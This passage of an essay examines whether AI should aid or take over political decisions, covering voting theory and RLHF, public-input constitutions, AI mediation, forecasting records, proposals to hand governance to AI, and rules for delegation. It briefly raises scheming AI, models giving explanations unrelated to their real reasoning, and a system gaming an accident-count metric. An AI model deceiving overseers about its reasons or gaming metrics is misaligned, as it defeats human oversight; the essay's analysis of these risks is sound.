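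The three parties do not fit this pattern. Slow lies between Continue and Stop, but the Halt party ranks it last. Each option is some party's last choice, so whichever option is put in the middle, one party will rank it last.

When people disagree only about timing, their views probably do lie along a line. In Bostrom's basic model, the grandmother and her granddaughter each gain from waiting until their own best launch date and lose from waiting longer. Both therefore have single-peaked preferences, and a vote among people like them would select the median voter's preferred date.

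Actual proposals usually involve more than a date. Someone may support a worldwide stop but consider a slowdown in one country worse than none. Someone else may support a slowdown supervised by public inspectors but not one that companies supervise themselves. When the options differ in both who controls the technology and how fast it develops, they can no longer be placed on one line, and cycles become possible.

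It would still take many voters like these to create a cycle. Suppose 40% of voters favour Continue, 30% Slow and 30% Stop, and all the Continue voters rank Stop last. If the Stop voters all rank Slow second, Slow beats Continue by 60 to 40 and Stop by 70 to 30. There is a cycle only if more than a third of the Stop voters rank Slow last and more than two-thirds of the Slow voters prefer Stop to Continue. A poll that asks only for first choices cannot measure either share, but one that asks for full rankings could. Until someone runs such a poll, it is unjustified to assume that the public's preferences form a cycle.

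### The voting rule inside a language model

AI developers already combine many people's values when they train their models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to predict their choices and score answers accordingly. The developer then trains the language model to produce answers with high scores. Combining people's choices this way is a matter of measurement if they agree on what makes an answer good, but it is closer to an election if they disagree.

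Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, survey research on what kind of election RLHF resembles. When it has unlimited comparisons and can score each answer separately, the standard reward model ranks answers exactly as the Borda count would. Developers who use this model have therefore chosen something close to a voting rule, whether or not they meant to. The Borda count favours answers that few people dislike, and its critics say that it rewards blandness. It can also overrule a majority. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) reports a simulation in which three-fifths of people ranked one answer first and the rest ranked it last. RLHF almost always gave a different answer, which the majority had ranked second.

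Near-copies of answers cause another problem. Suppose 60 of 100 raters prefer answer X to answer Y, so X wins. Someone then adds a paraphrase of Y, which everyone ranks just below Y. Under the Borda count, an answer gets a point each time a rater ranks it above another answer. Y now beats X by 140 points to 120, because all 100 raters rank Y above the paraphrase and only 60 rank X above it. Language models produce many paraphrases, so this could easily happen by accident. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to answers with many similar answers. It works, but somebody has to define what counts as similar. For example, "Slow down" and "slow down if China does too" use similar words, but a voter might think them very different policies.

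Some of the other faults are technical. When a single formula has to score every answer, it can rank an answer that all the raters rejected above the one they all preferred. If each rater makes only one comparison, nobody can distinguish a population that hardly cares from one that is evenly split between strong opposing views. Under some conditions, two comparisons per rater would be enough.

Majority preferences can form a cycle, in which one majority prefers X to Y, another prefers Y to Z, and a third prefers Z to X. In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove that no reward model can represent such a cycle. A reward model gives each answer a score, and no set of scores can put X above Y, Y above Z and Z above X. They also prove that a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of possible answers grows,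 but this proof assumes that people's rankings come from a particular random process. Real people often share opinions for the same reasons, so cycles may be less common among them.

One response is to have the model pick its answer at random, with probabilities chosen so that people would not, on average, prefer any other answer or mixture of answers. For the three-party parliament, each option would get a one-in-three chance. This could work well for a chatbot, which answers the same question many times and can give different users different views. But a country choosing a pace for AI needs one decision, and the two-thirds who disliked the result would have good reason to ask for another draw.

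Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, had already applied Arrow's theorem to RLHF, concluding that no unique voting rule can align a model while treating all raters equally. Mishra wants developers to disclose which rule they use, which is a good idea because two companies with identical ratings could otherwise train different models without anyone knowing why. Mishra also relies on the economist Amartya Sen's theorem that no rule can always respect both unanimous preferences and the right of at least two people to decide their own private matters. Mishra infers from this that no model can suit everyone, and recommends models for narrower groups of users. However, Sen's theorem shows only that such conflicts can arise. Separate models are still a sensible way to handle many disagreements about how a chatbot should talk, but they don't help when a government needs one system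 for all its citizens, as Conitzer and colleagues point out, or when the whole world will have to live with the same launch date.

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) cites evidence that RLHF can give too little weight to minorities. It offers a method that makes it easier to train a model for social goals other than maximizing total welfare, but designers still have to choose the goal.

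### What people would want if they knew more

All these methods use people's preferences as they are. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004), an American writer on AI safety, proposes correcting the preferences first when choosing a goal for an AI much more capable than people. He imagines Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so in a sense Fred wants box B. Yudkowsky argues that the AI should likewise work out what humanity would want if people "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together, and then act on the wishes that agree.

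The AI would consider how strong and clear people's wishes are as well as how many people hold them, so a strong, clear wish held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60%. It would also need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. If people's wishes turned out to be too chaotic to predict, the AI would call a programmer or shut down rather than guess.

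Under this plan, the AI can act only where people's corrected wishes converge, so the plan's usefulness depends on how much they do. Fred is an easy case because he wanted a diamond all along. Members of the Growth and Halt parties might also agree if they knew a slowdown's effects, and Koçak and colleagues' finding that experts' root disagreements are mostly factual gives this hope some support. But if Berlin was right that wholly good and rational people can still disagree about ends, corrected wishes will still conflict on some of the questions where people most need an answer.

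*Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* raises a different doubt. It contrasts a hunter-gatherer who hopes to become chief with a computer scientist absorbed in an abstract puzzle. Their societies shaped what each wants. If the AI tries to work out what the hunter-gatherer would want after growing up further, the result may depend on which society it imagines him growing up in. Two careful programmers could imagine different societies and reach different conclusions about what he would want.

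Yudkowsky did not claim that all wishes would converge. Where humanity's future is unpredictable, he wanted the AI to leave options open until people decide. This cautious default is not neutral on the pace of AI, because keeping options open means slowing or stopping, and the Growth party opposes both. He also admitted that the programmers would have influence, writing that "The decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision." They would start from everyone now alive and let the result determine whether to include chimpanzees.

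Yudkowsky did not want people to use the idea on one another. He wrote that if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, nobody should believe a politician who claims to be following Fred's deeper wishes. He made an exception for a future AI because he expected it to predict people far better than any politician can. Someone who accepts the authority claim will answer that Fred's refusal should count no matter how good the prediction is.

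### A constitution by public vote

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, tried something much more modest. Anthropic trains its models partly by Constitutional AI, in which a model judges answers against a written list of principles called a constitution. Company staff had put together the existing constitution. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 1,002 American adults to help write another.

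The sample was representative by age, gender, income and region, although the researchers left out people who had never heard of generative AI. Participants voted on one another's statements about how a chatbot should behave and could add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers kept 275 statements after removing duplicates, nonsense, offensive remarks and proposals that they could not train into a model, such as having the AI report illegal activity.

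To choose among these statements, the researchers used software to sort the participants into two groups by how they had voted. For each statement, they estimated the share of each group that agreed and multiplied the two shares. They set the cut-off at 0.723 so that the public's constitution would contain 95 ideas, the same number as Anthropic's. A statement with 90% support in one group and 80% in the other would score 0.72 and narrowly fail, although it would easily win an ordinary referendum.

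*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) calls the process a kind of majority rule. The multiplication does protect a minority if the software recognises it as a group. But if 5% of each group object strongly to a principle and everyone else agrees with it, the principle scores 0.90 and passes easily.

About half the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped. The public's constitution put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. The researchers then trained two models that differed only in their constitution. The models did about equally well at mathematics and language, and human raters noticed little difference in how helpful or harmless they were. But the model with the public's constitution showed less bias on all nine social dimensions in a standard test.

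However, the experiment did not resolve conflicts of value. Participants voted on each principle separately, and the researchers left the trade-off to the model when two principles conflicted. They write that choosing such trade-offs will need much more human input. They also could not directly measure whether the model followed its constitution. *C3AI* (2025), a later study of how to write and evaluate constitutions, noted that nobody had yet investigated how far such models follow a specific principle.

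### The Habermas Machine

Participants in Anthropic's experiment voted on statements but did not discuss them. Tessler and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, used a language model to help small groups reach agreement. They called the model the Habermas Machine, after Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher who studied how people reach understanding through argument.

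Each member of a group first writes down an opinion. The model, which was trained to maximise the group's approval, drafts a statement that it predicts the whole group will endorse, and revises it after the members criticise it. Tessler and colleagues tested the model in Britain with 5,734 participants, on subjects that included Brexit, immigration, the minimum wage and universal childcare. They report that participants preferred the model's statements to those of human mediators, and rated them clearer, more informative and less biased. Groups were also less divided after using the model, but not after their members merely shared opinions.

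This is encouraging because it suggests that some apparent conflicts of value shrink when people see a fair statement of what they have in common. It is harder to know how much they agreed on. A model optimized for approval may write vague statements, because these are easier to endorse. All three parties in the parliament might endorse "AI development must serve the public and avoid catastrophe" without having decided what to do. A test closer to politics would have each group choose one policy after the discussion, then check whether members who lost the vote accepted the result.

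Later commentators have been interested but cautious. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* notes that relatively little empirical work has tested how well language models do such jobs. Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* accepts the statistical findings but argues that AI should support the human relationships in democratic debate. If citizens negotiate only with a drafting program, they may agree on a text without learning to trust the people they disagree with, whose cooperation they will need for the next decision.

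### Who counts, which rule, which options

Someone has to decide whose preferences count before a vote or an algorithm can combine them. Mishra reports that about half of OpenAI's raters were from the Philippines and Bangladesh, and that the company selected raters who agreed with its researchers. A developer could draw raters by lot instead, as organisers do for citizens' assemblies, but it would still have to choose which population to draw from. An American vote on whether to slow down AI development would leave out billions of people who would share the risks of AI and the cures it might bring. Nobody can poll future generations, and Bostrom's results change completely depending on whether they are counted.

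The choice of rule is partly technical. Mathematicians can prove that one rule resists distortion from near-copies of an option, or that another sometimes ignores a unanimous preference, and these are good reasons to prefer some rules to others. On questions of fact, the jury theorem gives conditions under which a majority is more reliable than a single voter. But it is a question of fairness whether a broadly tolerable option should beat one that a narrow majority loves, or whether experienced raters should have extra votes.

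Somebody also has to choose the options, and that choice can change the result. In the 23-voter example, Stop wins the Borda count if Continue is on the ballot but loses to Slow if Continue is removed. Anthropic's researchers judged a proposal to have the model report crimes unworkable and removed it before the votes took effect. They may well have been right, but participants then could not adopt the proposal, however many of them supported it.

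A group could vote on all these matters, but it would need a rule for that vote as well. In practice, people stop this regress by relying on procedures they already accept. Citizens who disagree bitterly about the pace of AI may still agree that their parliament should settle the question by majority vote, even if they agree on nothing deeper. No such procedure exists for the whole world, so a launch that one country approves by a fair vote may still impose risks on people who had no say.

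## Whether an AI system could exercise political judgement

A parliament with a fair voting rule still needs people who can foresee the consequences of its decisions. According to the skill claim, this takes a practical ability that theory and data cannot replace. An AI system learns from data, so if the claim is right, it may never acquire this ability. But even an imperfect AI system would be useful if it did better than the people who decide now.

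### How well experts predict politics

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about two decades, ending in 2003, collecting forecasts from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. They gave more than 80,000 estimates of the probability of events such as a government falling or a country's growth speeding up. Tetlock published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). On average, the experts did about as well as a "dart-throwing chimp", meaning someone who gives every outcome the same chance. He found no field in which they clearly beat even crude formulas that extended recent trends. Those with more expertise were more confident but no more accurate. The better forecasters, whom he called foxes, drew on many ideas and changed their minds often.

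Experts can know a good deal and still score this badly. A common way to score a forecast is to take the gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not) and square it, so lower scores are better. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Now take an expert who says 90% every time and is right 70% of the time:

average score = 0.7 × (0.1)² + 0.3 × (0.9)² = 0.007 + 0.243 = 0.25

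She is right much more often than a coin flip would be, but her overconfidence cancels out the advantage. If she had said 70% each time, she would have scored 0.21.

Tetlock's study measured how well people predict events that they mostly watch from outside. A minister also has to know what will happen if she acts, and she sees the outcome of only the option she chooses. If she delays a launch, nobody can score the forecast of what an immediate launch would have done. Statesmen also have to notice which questions are worth asking, which the study didn't test because the researchers wrote the questions. And most of the experts in the study were not statesmen, so a defender of Berlin could say that Tetlock tested the wrong people. Still, Berlin thought that good statesmen see where events are heading. This should show up in forecasts, so after Tetlock's study, anyone who claims the skill should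 be able to point to a record of accurate ones.

AI forecasters have been catching up with the best human ones. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that superforecasters still beat the leading language models on its ForecastBench test, but that the models would match them around the end of 2026 if the recent trend continued.

Suppose a model becomes better at forecasting than any person. It estimates a 30% chance that a rival company will race ahead if a minister announces a delay publicly, and a 15% chance if she first negotiates in private for a month. Anticipating how rivals will react is a large part of what Berlin meant by political judgement, so the model has some of that skill. But negotiating in private means not telling parliament for a month, and the minister still has to decide whether halving the risk justifies that. She may also do better with a third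 option that nobody has asked the model about. A language model can suggest dozens of options, but its ability to pick the one worth pursuing is harder to test than its ability to forecast.

### The argument from human error

One case for machine judgement starts from records like Tetlock's. The argument is that governments owe citizens competent decisions, so they have a duty to use a provably better method of deciding if one becomes available. It draws on the American philosopher Jason Brennan, who holds that taking away people's liberty or property through an incompetent decision is presumptively unjust.

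Some of the evidence for human incompetence is weaker than it looks. A famous study found that eight Israeli parole judges granted about 65% of requests right after a meal break, then a steadily smaller share until the next break. Critics replied that the cases did not come up in random order, so hunger may explain little of the pattern.

An AI system that avoids failures of expert analysis has not yet shown any political judgement. For example, the Gates Foundation put $1.7 billion into creating small schools after research on 1,662 schools in Pennsylvania found that the best ones were usually small. But the worst schools were usually small too, because chance affects the average of a small group more than that of a large one. The results of a school with 100 pupils vary by chance about three times as much as those of a school with 900. An AI system could have caught the foundation's mistake,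 but so could a competent statistician.

The psychologist Paul Meehl found in 1954 that simple statistical formulas often predicted at least as well as clinicians. According to Daniel Kahneman, some 200 further studies produced no convincing case of intuition beating the formulas. But the studies mostly covered repeated cases with clear outcomes. Kahneman and Gary Klein, who usually disagreed about intuition, concluded in 2009 that people can trust it only if their surroundings are regular enough to predict and they have had long practice in learning the regularities. Nurses and firefighters often meet both conditions, but long-term political forecasters do not.

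This weakens the case for trusting the instincts of veteran politicians, but it also limits machines. An AI system can find patterns too faint or complicated for people to see, but it cannot learn a pattern that does not exist. The argument is therefore stronger for decisions governments make repeatedly, such as how to adjust a benefit, than for the first launch of a superintelligent system. It also supports a duty to consult the AI system more than a duty to obey it.

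Arguments from incompetence can also support conclusions their proponents did not intend. Slater (2025), in *Political Decision-making, Lottocracy, and AI*, examines an argument for replacing ordinary parliaments with single-issue legislatures, and contends that if it worked, it would also support making decisions with advanced AI.

### Sætra's AI technocracy

In *A shallow defence of a technocracy of artificial intelligence*, the political theorist Henrik Skaug Sætra (2020) defends a technocracy (government by technical specialists) in which AI replaces the specialists. He notes that AI already outperforms people at some kinds of strategic reasoning and analysis. If it also became good at forming policy, he concludes, such a system might in theory improve participation and legitimacy as well as efficiency. His defence depends on people keeping control of society's direction and fundamental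 goals. In a later interview, Pondering AI's *The Problem of Democracy with Henrik Skaug Sætra*, he advised against going "all out" on technocracy.

Sætra's condition resembles Weber's division between ends, which people choose, and means, which specialists find. But broad goals leave most conflicts of value unresolved. Citizens could instruct the system to pursue "health, safety and prosperity" and still disagree about whether to release medical AI before inspectors have finished checking it. If the system treats this as a choice of means, it will make the decision they disagree about. People would have to give it priorities as well as goals, and revise those priorities whenever a new conflict appeared.

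### Handing over to well-aligned AI

The pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (June 2026) makes a bolder case in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, arguing that people should eventually hand most high-stakes decisions to AI systems. The blogger thinks these systems could become more virtuous than people, because developers can build them with moral aims, whereas evolution was indifferent to morality. They could also become far more intelligent than people and decide quickly enough to cope with very rapid technological change. The blogger would already prefer Claude's decisions to those of most presidents if Claude were coherent enough for the job, which it is not.

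Under the proposal, a handover should wait until there is strong evidence that the systems are not scheming. The systems should also be good at philosophy, willing to change their values in response to arguments, and otherwise stable in what they want. They should be intelligent enough for the decisions they would make and have a record of good decisions on smaller matters, such as running a company.

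Two of these conditions are hard to meet together. Testers can examine only the values a system has now, but this system is supposed to revise its values. Bentham's Bulldog wants it to do so only for good reasons. Someone then has to judge whether its reasons are good, and people were going to hand decisions over to it partly because they are not very good at judging that. A system's record at a company would be useful evidence of how well it reads rivals and staff. It would be weaker evidence about politics, because a company's shareholders mostly share an aim and those who dislike its strategy can sell their shares.

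Scott Alexander, an American blogger, defends a related view in *Against Against Handover*. He separates successionism, the belief that AI should replace people as rulers even at their expense, from handoverism, the belief that people may serve their own interests best by putting well-aligned AI in positions of control. He sees the state as a service provider and thinks it makes sense to automate legislators for the same reason as dustmen, if machines do the job better. But legislators also decide which services to provide and who should bear the costs. Voters disagree about both, whereas the people on a street agree about what should happen to their rubbish.

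Some of the forms of handover that Alexander describes take account of this. One is a "Parliament of Angels", which Parekh (2026) describes in *AI* as giving each person an AI representative that votes as that person would after thousands of hours of study. This would preserve disagreement about values and automate only the study and the voting. Alexander's strongest visions go further. In one, an aligned AI wins a presidential election, so voters at least choose who decides. In another, people ask a godlike AI to arrange the world as it sees fit.

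Leaders of AI companies tend to publicly reject handing control over to AI. In a reply reprinted in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wants people to surrender their free will to AI. Mowshowitz argues in *Being Against Handoverism* that the companies have no better plan, and that the only better one he knows of is not to build superintelligent AI. If he is right, AI systems may end up making political decisions even if no one has shown that they are good at it.

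### Reckoning and judgement

The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith denies that present methods can produce judgement. In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), he distinguishes judgement from reckoning, in which a system manipulates symbols without any commitment to whether they represent the world correctly. He defines judgement as "dispassionate deliberative thought, grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action". To have it, a system would need to tell things apart from its representations of them, distinguish what is actual from what is merely possible, and care about the difference. In Smith's view, an AI system that recommends a launch date may calculate very well without grasping that real people could die.

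In *Artificial intelligence and the problem of judgment*, Pamuk (2023) objects that this ideal is very demanding. Smith admits that people often fall short of it too. Their capacity for judgement is therefore, on its own, a weak reason to insist that a person make every important decision. Pamuk asks how often people exercise judgement well, what happens when they do not, and whether a machine's failures would be worse. We might not need an AI system to care if its calculations reliably protected us.

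Pamuk also argues that Smith relies on a particular moral outlook. For a utilitarian, calculating results better means reasoning better morally. Thomas Hobbes defined reason as "nothing but reckoning". Standards of intelligence have also changed. People in the eighteenth century saw great mental arithmetic as a sign of genius, but respect for it fell once machines could do it.

Smith has a practical point that survives this criticism. Suppose a ministry tells an AI system to reduce reported accidents, and the number falls because companies have stopped reporting them. An official who cares about the victims will notice that the figure no longer reflects how many accidents happen, while a system that aims only to lower the figure will treat the fall as a success. Testers could check for this by giving a system misleading figures along with hints of what really happened, and seeing whether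 it raises the alarm. A system that did so consistently, in situations unlike any in its training, would have the part of judgement, as Smith describes it, that citizens most need, whatever was going on inside the system.

Smith gives no rule for telling which tasks need judgement. Pamuk finds a possible rule in the work of the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh, who follows Hannah Arendt in thinking that people develop political judgement by engaging with one another's points of view. On this account, a task needs judgement when it requires a decision about a world that people share but see differently. Choosing a country's launch date therefore needs judgement in a way that checking a tax return mostly does not. A language model can already describe how a decision will look to a pensioner or a software engineer, but it does not have to live alongside them afterwards. Arendt's followers think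 that living with others after a decision is part of how people learn to judge.

### Ambiguity and contingency

In *The epistemic impossibility of an artificial intelligence take-over of democracy* (2023), the Spanish philosopher Daniel Innerarity argues that AI would govern worse than people however far the technology advances, though he does not deny that people could put it in charge. He reasons that politics deals with ambiguous and uncertain situations, while algorithms need well-defined problems and reduce what they process to binary categories. In his view, they cannot decide what is relevant in a situation nobody foresaw, or ask whether the problem itself makes sense.

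This describes older software better than it describes language models. A program can express doubt or list several readings of an ambiguous sentence, even though the computer stores everything in binary. A user can give a language model a muddled complaint, ask what the real problem is, and often get a sensible answer. Innerarity contrasts a child who recognises cats after seeing two pictures with machines that need enormous numbers of them. That gap comes from particular training methods, and better methods may narrow it. Innerarity has therefore not proved that AI cannot handle political ambiguity, though these points do not show that it handles it well.

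Innerarity's argument from contingency is better. He writes that politics begins when a government has gathered all the information and consulted all the experts but still does not clearly know what to do. More calculation will not remove the need to decide. But a machine could also make that decision, and if no answer is clearly right, it is hard to say that it has chosen less well than a person would. Innerarity's remaining objection is that democratic decisions are legitimate because the people have authorised them, rather than because they are good. This is a version of the authority claim, and it does not depend on any weakness in machines.

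Direct tests of political reasoning are rare. In one, described in *AI's perfect scores won't fix imperfect politics*, Turobov (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to act as a member of a high-level political committee and consider the British government's scheme to compensate people the health service had infected with contaminated blood. The model recommended rejecting the regulations and sending them back for changes to things such as timelines, budgets and monitoring. Turobov thought this was far from sensible politics because it treated a moral debt as an administrative problem. Many of the victims had waited decades, and some would die during another delay.

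This was a single trial of a model that is now old, and Turobov alone judged the answer. A human committee might also return badly drafted regulations. But he is right that high scores in mathematics or translation do not show how a system handles conflicting interests. He suggests tests with a common core, covering matters such as human rights, and optional parts for particular countries. Experienced politicians from opposing parties could mark the answers without knowing which came from people, which would make it harder to dismiss the result as one reader's opinion.

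### What a politician does all day

Voters may be less worried than philosophers about giving AI a political role. In a 2021 survey by IE University in Spain, 51% of Europeans supported replacing at least some politicians with AI, as did over 75% of Chinese respondents, 40% of Americans and 31% of Britons. Lechterman begins *The Perfect Politician* with these figures, then asks what the various proposals for using AI in politics assume politicians are for.

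Some developers have tried to run chatbots for office, including Alisa against Vladimir Putin in Russia's 2018 presidential election and SAM in New Zealand. Such candidates do not get tired and are hard to bribe. But besides answering questions and voting, a politician has to strike deals with other politicians, manage staff, serve on committees and meet people with different stakes in a decision. Lechterman concedes that an advanced AI agent might one day do all of this better than most people, but denies that a chatbot could do it without supervision.

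The physicist César Hidalgo would replace politicians with personal bots, which citizens would train and which would negotiate laws with one another. Lechterman replies that politicians do more than process preferences. Good ones also find expertise, plan strategy and persuade people. In what the writer Jamie Susskind calls data democracy, the government would learn what people want from their purchases, searches and movements. But someone who spends hours reading bad news may not want a law that provides more of it. Both schemes also leave out public debate, in which people sometimes discover that they want something different from what they thought.

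Lechterman's most radical case is the "algocrat", an imagined system that reads everything humanity has digitised and governs by its own judgement of justice and the common good. It treats citizens' preferences as evidence but is not bound by them. It is the only system he considers that would need political judgement in the full sense, because it would have to decide which preferences deserve weight as well as how to satisfy them.

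### AI systems in government posts

AI systems appointed to government posts have had much less power than their titles suggest. In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, made Diella, a computer-generated assistant, his minister for public procurement, promising that it would end corruption in state contracts. The presidential decree on the new government made Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister, so he kept the legal power.

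An incorruptible procurement system would be valuable, but someone would still have to decide how much weight to give a low price against fast delivery or local jobs. *Алгоритъмът в Овалния кабинет*, an opinion piece in the Bulgarian outlet Pogled.info, similarly complains that automation moves discretion to whoever maintains the data and sets the weights. A bidder who once bribed an official could try bribing a programmer instead. Publishing the weights before each tender would make this harder and let parliament debate them.

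The piece also mentions a small Japanese party whose new leader, a 25-year-old doctoral student, announced that an AI was the real leader and he was only its assistant. But unless he has committed to following its answers, he still decides what to ask and whether to act on the reply.

The United Arab Emirates announced in June 2025 that an AI system would join its cabinet as an advisory member from January 2026. The system would analyse decisions and give technical advice, but ministers would still make the decisions. In 2026 the country's prime minister announced a larger plan for autonomous AI agents to run half of federal government operations within two years, according to *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*. Running operations is different from choosing policy, and the announcement does not show that the agents can do the work.

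*Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen* argues that automation appeals to autocrats because they cannot trust capable subordinates, who may steal, leak or plot against them. But AI systems still need engineers, and the ruler then depends on them. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi similarly deny that even artificial general intelligence promises a truly "post-human bureaucracy". In all these cases, one can tell who governs by looking at who instructs the system and who can overrule it.

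An adviser without formal power may still end up deciding. In *Types of Handoff to AIs*, the American AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo distinguishes handing over trust from handing over decisions. People hand over trust when they rely on an AI system not to betray them, though it could. They hand over decisions when the system decides for itself, officially or in practice. A president who makes every decision himself but bases all of them on one system's briefings comes close to handing over decisions. *Three thoughts on civilisational handoff* adds that AI systems might later return decisions to people, and so advises against dismantling human institutions in the meantime. Keeping them is also sensible because officials who never practise deciding will be poor judges of the advice they get.

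### Caputo's rules for delegation

Governments already delegate to bodies that know more than they do. A legislature that sets up an environmental agency cannot check the agency's chemistry, and the agency may drift from its purpose. In *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, Caputo (2025) sees the same two problems in delegating to AI and draws on American administrative law for ways to handle them.

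- **A guiding principle.** Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, not just a grant of power.
- **Matters never delegated.** Congress must be extremely explicit before an agency can decide questions of major importance, and some matters may have to stay with people altogether.
- **Stated reasons.** An agency must consider the whole record and give the true reasons for its decision, not plausible ones invented afterwards. Courts can check this even when they cannot judge whether the decision was right.
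- **Public comment.** People whom a rule would affect get notice of it and a chance to object, and often know things that the agency does not.

Caputo uses the example of a threshold that determines when a developer must run a comprehensive evaluation of a system's risks. Suppose a ministry asks an AI system to set this threshold and tells it only to "protect the public". That instruction would be too vague, because it would leave the AI to decide how much worse a missed danger is than an unnecessary evaluation. If the AI treated a missed danger as 9 times worse, it would require an evaluation at a 10% probability of danger. If it treated a missed danger as 99 times worse, it would require one at 1%. The ministry would therefore be delegating a value judgement along with the technical work. American courts have often accepted principles as vague as this one, so the ministry should set itself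 a stricter standard than the law does.

Suppose the ministry chooses a ratio of 99, which sets the threshold at a 1% chance that a model is dangerous. The AI then has to find out which models meet that threshold. It might conclude that they are the ones that score above 60 out of 100 on a test of hacking ability.

The ratio should never be delegated. Caputo suggests that critical risk thresholds may need to be designed by humans, or by AI systems under close human instruction. In his example, he would let an AI do much of the research, but thinks an accountable person might still have to accept or reject the result. This safeguard is weak if the minister is shown only a score of 60 and asked to sign. She would have more to decide if the system also showed her the scores that ratios of 9 and 999 would produce, and how many developers each would affect.

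For the third rule, the system should explain why it chose 60 rather than 50. MINT Research's *Legitimacy, Authority, Democracy, Explanation, in Oxford Studies in Political Philosophy* summarises the philosopher Seth Lazar's reason for requiring this, which is that people must be able to know about and challenge the power that governs them, and opaque computer systems may make this impossible. However, a language model can write a convincing explanation that has little to do with how it reached its answer. Caputo hopes that tools for examining a model's internal workings and monitoring its written reasoning will eventually give people more insight than they have into human agencies. A simpler check is to rerun the system with different evidence, which nobody can do with a human agency. If the system claims that it chose 60 because of a recent attack on a bank, auditors can remove the attack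 from its evidence and run it again. If the answer is still 60, the attack was probably not the reason.

Public comment could improve the number itself. A hospital might point out that it updates its software only once a year, so even a model that scores 50 could break in. Aristotle thought practical wisdom required this kind of particular knowledge, which a system trained on general data may lack. An AI can read every comment, but opponents can also use AI to submit a million of them. The ministry would have to make the system respond to distinct facts and arguments rather than to how many comments it receives, and have people check whether good objections ever change the result.

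Caputo calls his analysis preliminary. These procedures also take time, and Bentham's Bulldog thinks some future decisions will have to be made faster than any person can make them. If so, officials could apply the rules to standing instructions, as when a government agrees in advance when an air force may fire. This works only for emergencies somebody has foreseen. In others, officials would have to choose between a slow human response and a fast one nobody had approved.

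### If the machine had flawless skill

A hypothetical AI system has never been wrong about how any rival, minister or voter will react to a delay, which week is best for announcing one, or what words will hold a coalition together.

The skill claim would then be much weaker. A defender could say that the system's ability is still not a theory, because nobody can write it down, just as a conductor cannot put all her skill into a manual. That might be true, but it would no longer be a reason to leave the decisions to people.

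The value claim would still hold if political judgement is what Berlin described, a skill that wicked and virtuous leaders can share. A system with that skill could get either Fast or Slow through parliament, but someone would have to tell it which to pursue. If political judgement is what Aristotle described, a system that had it would also identify which end was right. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog hopes for such systems. On this view, reflective AI systems would find the moral truths if there are any. If there are none, the systems should act as a parliament of the theories that people would hold after ideal reflection. In the blogger's example, 50% of the seats go to totalists, who want the greatest total wellbeing, 30% to people with a person-affecting view, and 20% to those who think an extra life adds value only above a certain level of wellbeing. No group has a majority, so the outcome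 depends on a voting rule that somebody has to choose.

Even if the system found the right balance of values, citizens who disagreed with it could not independently confirm that it had. They could not infer this from its record of predictions, because a system can predict what people will do and still be wrong about what they ought to do. Informed people would still disagree when the time came to act, which is enough for the weaker version of the value claim to hold.

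The authority claim would be untouched, because it already supposes that somebody knows the best answer.

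## Whether better judgement gives a right to decide

The argument that those who know best should rule takes the same form whether the knower is a human expert or a flawless AI system. In Plato's *Republic*, Socrates compares a democracy to a ship whose sailors quarrel over the helm. None of them has learned navigation, and they dismiss the one man who has learned it as a useless stargazer. Plato concluded that philosophers should govern. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Democracy*, he also thought that democracy undermines expertise, because politicians who want to win office have to appeal to what poorly informed people already think is right.

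The ship analogy makes rule by the knowledgeable look more obvious than it is, because everyone aboard presumably wants to reach the same port. A navigator knows how to get to Egypt, but she can't tell from her training whether to go there. The authority claim raises the further question of whether a navigator who also knew which port would be best for everyone would be entitled to take the helm from passengers who want to go somewhere else.

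### The case for epistocracy

Epistocracy is government that gives more political power to those who know more. Plato would have given them all of it. John Stuart Mill, the nineteenth-century British philosopher, proposed a milder version in which every rational adult would have a vote and better-educated people would have several. Brennan (2011) argued in *The Right to a Competent Electorate* for taking the vote away from citizens who know too little.

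Brennan asks readers to imagine three juries. One ignores the evidence, one relies on conspiracy theories, and one convicts a man for being a Muslim. Brennan thinks a defendant has no duty to accept any of these verdicts, even a correct one, because the jurors exposed him to serious risk without taking proper care. From these cases he derives the "competence principle", his objection to incompetent decisions about other people's liberty or property. The principle also covers decisions by morally unreasonable people, and careless decisions by people who are usually competent. Brennan holds voters to the same standard as jurors because they choose who holds power over everyone's liberty and property, and nobody can opt out of the result. He discusses making voters take an exam on basic social science and the candidates, similar to a driving test.

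Under this principle, incompetent people should not rule, but being competent does not give anyone a right to rule. If a parliament understood too little about AI to vote on a launch, that would not give the engineers who do understand it, or their model, the right to decide. At most, parliament would have a duty to consult them.

### Estlund's reply

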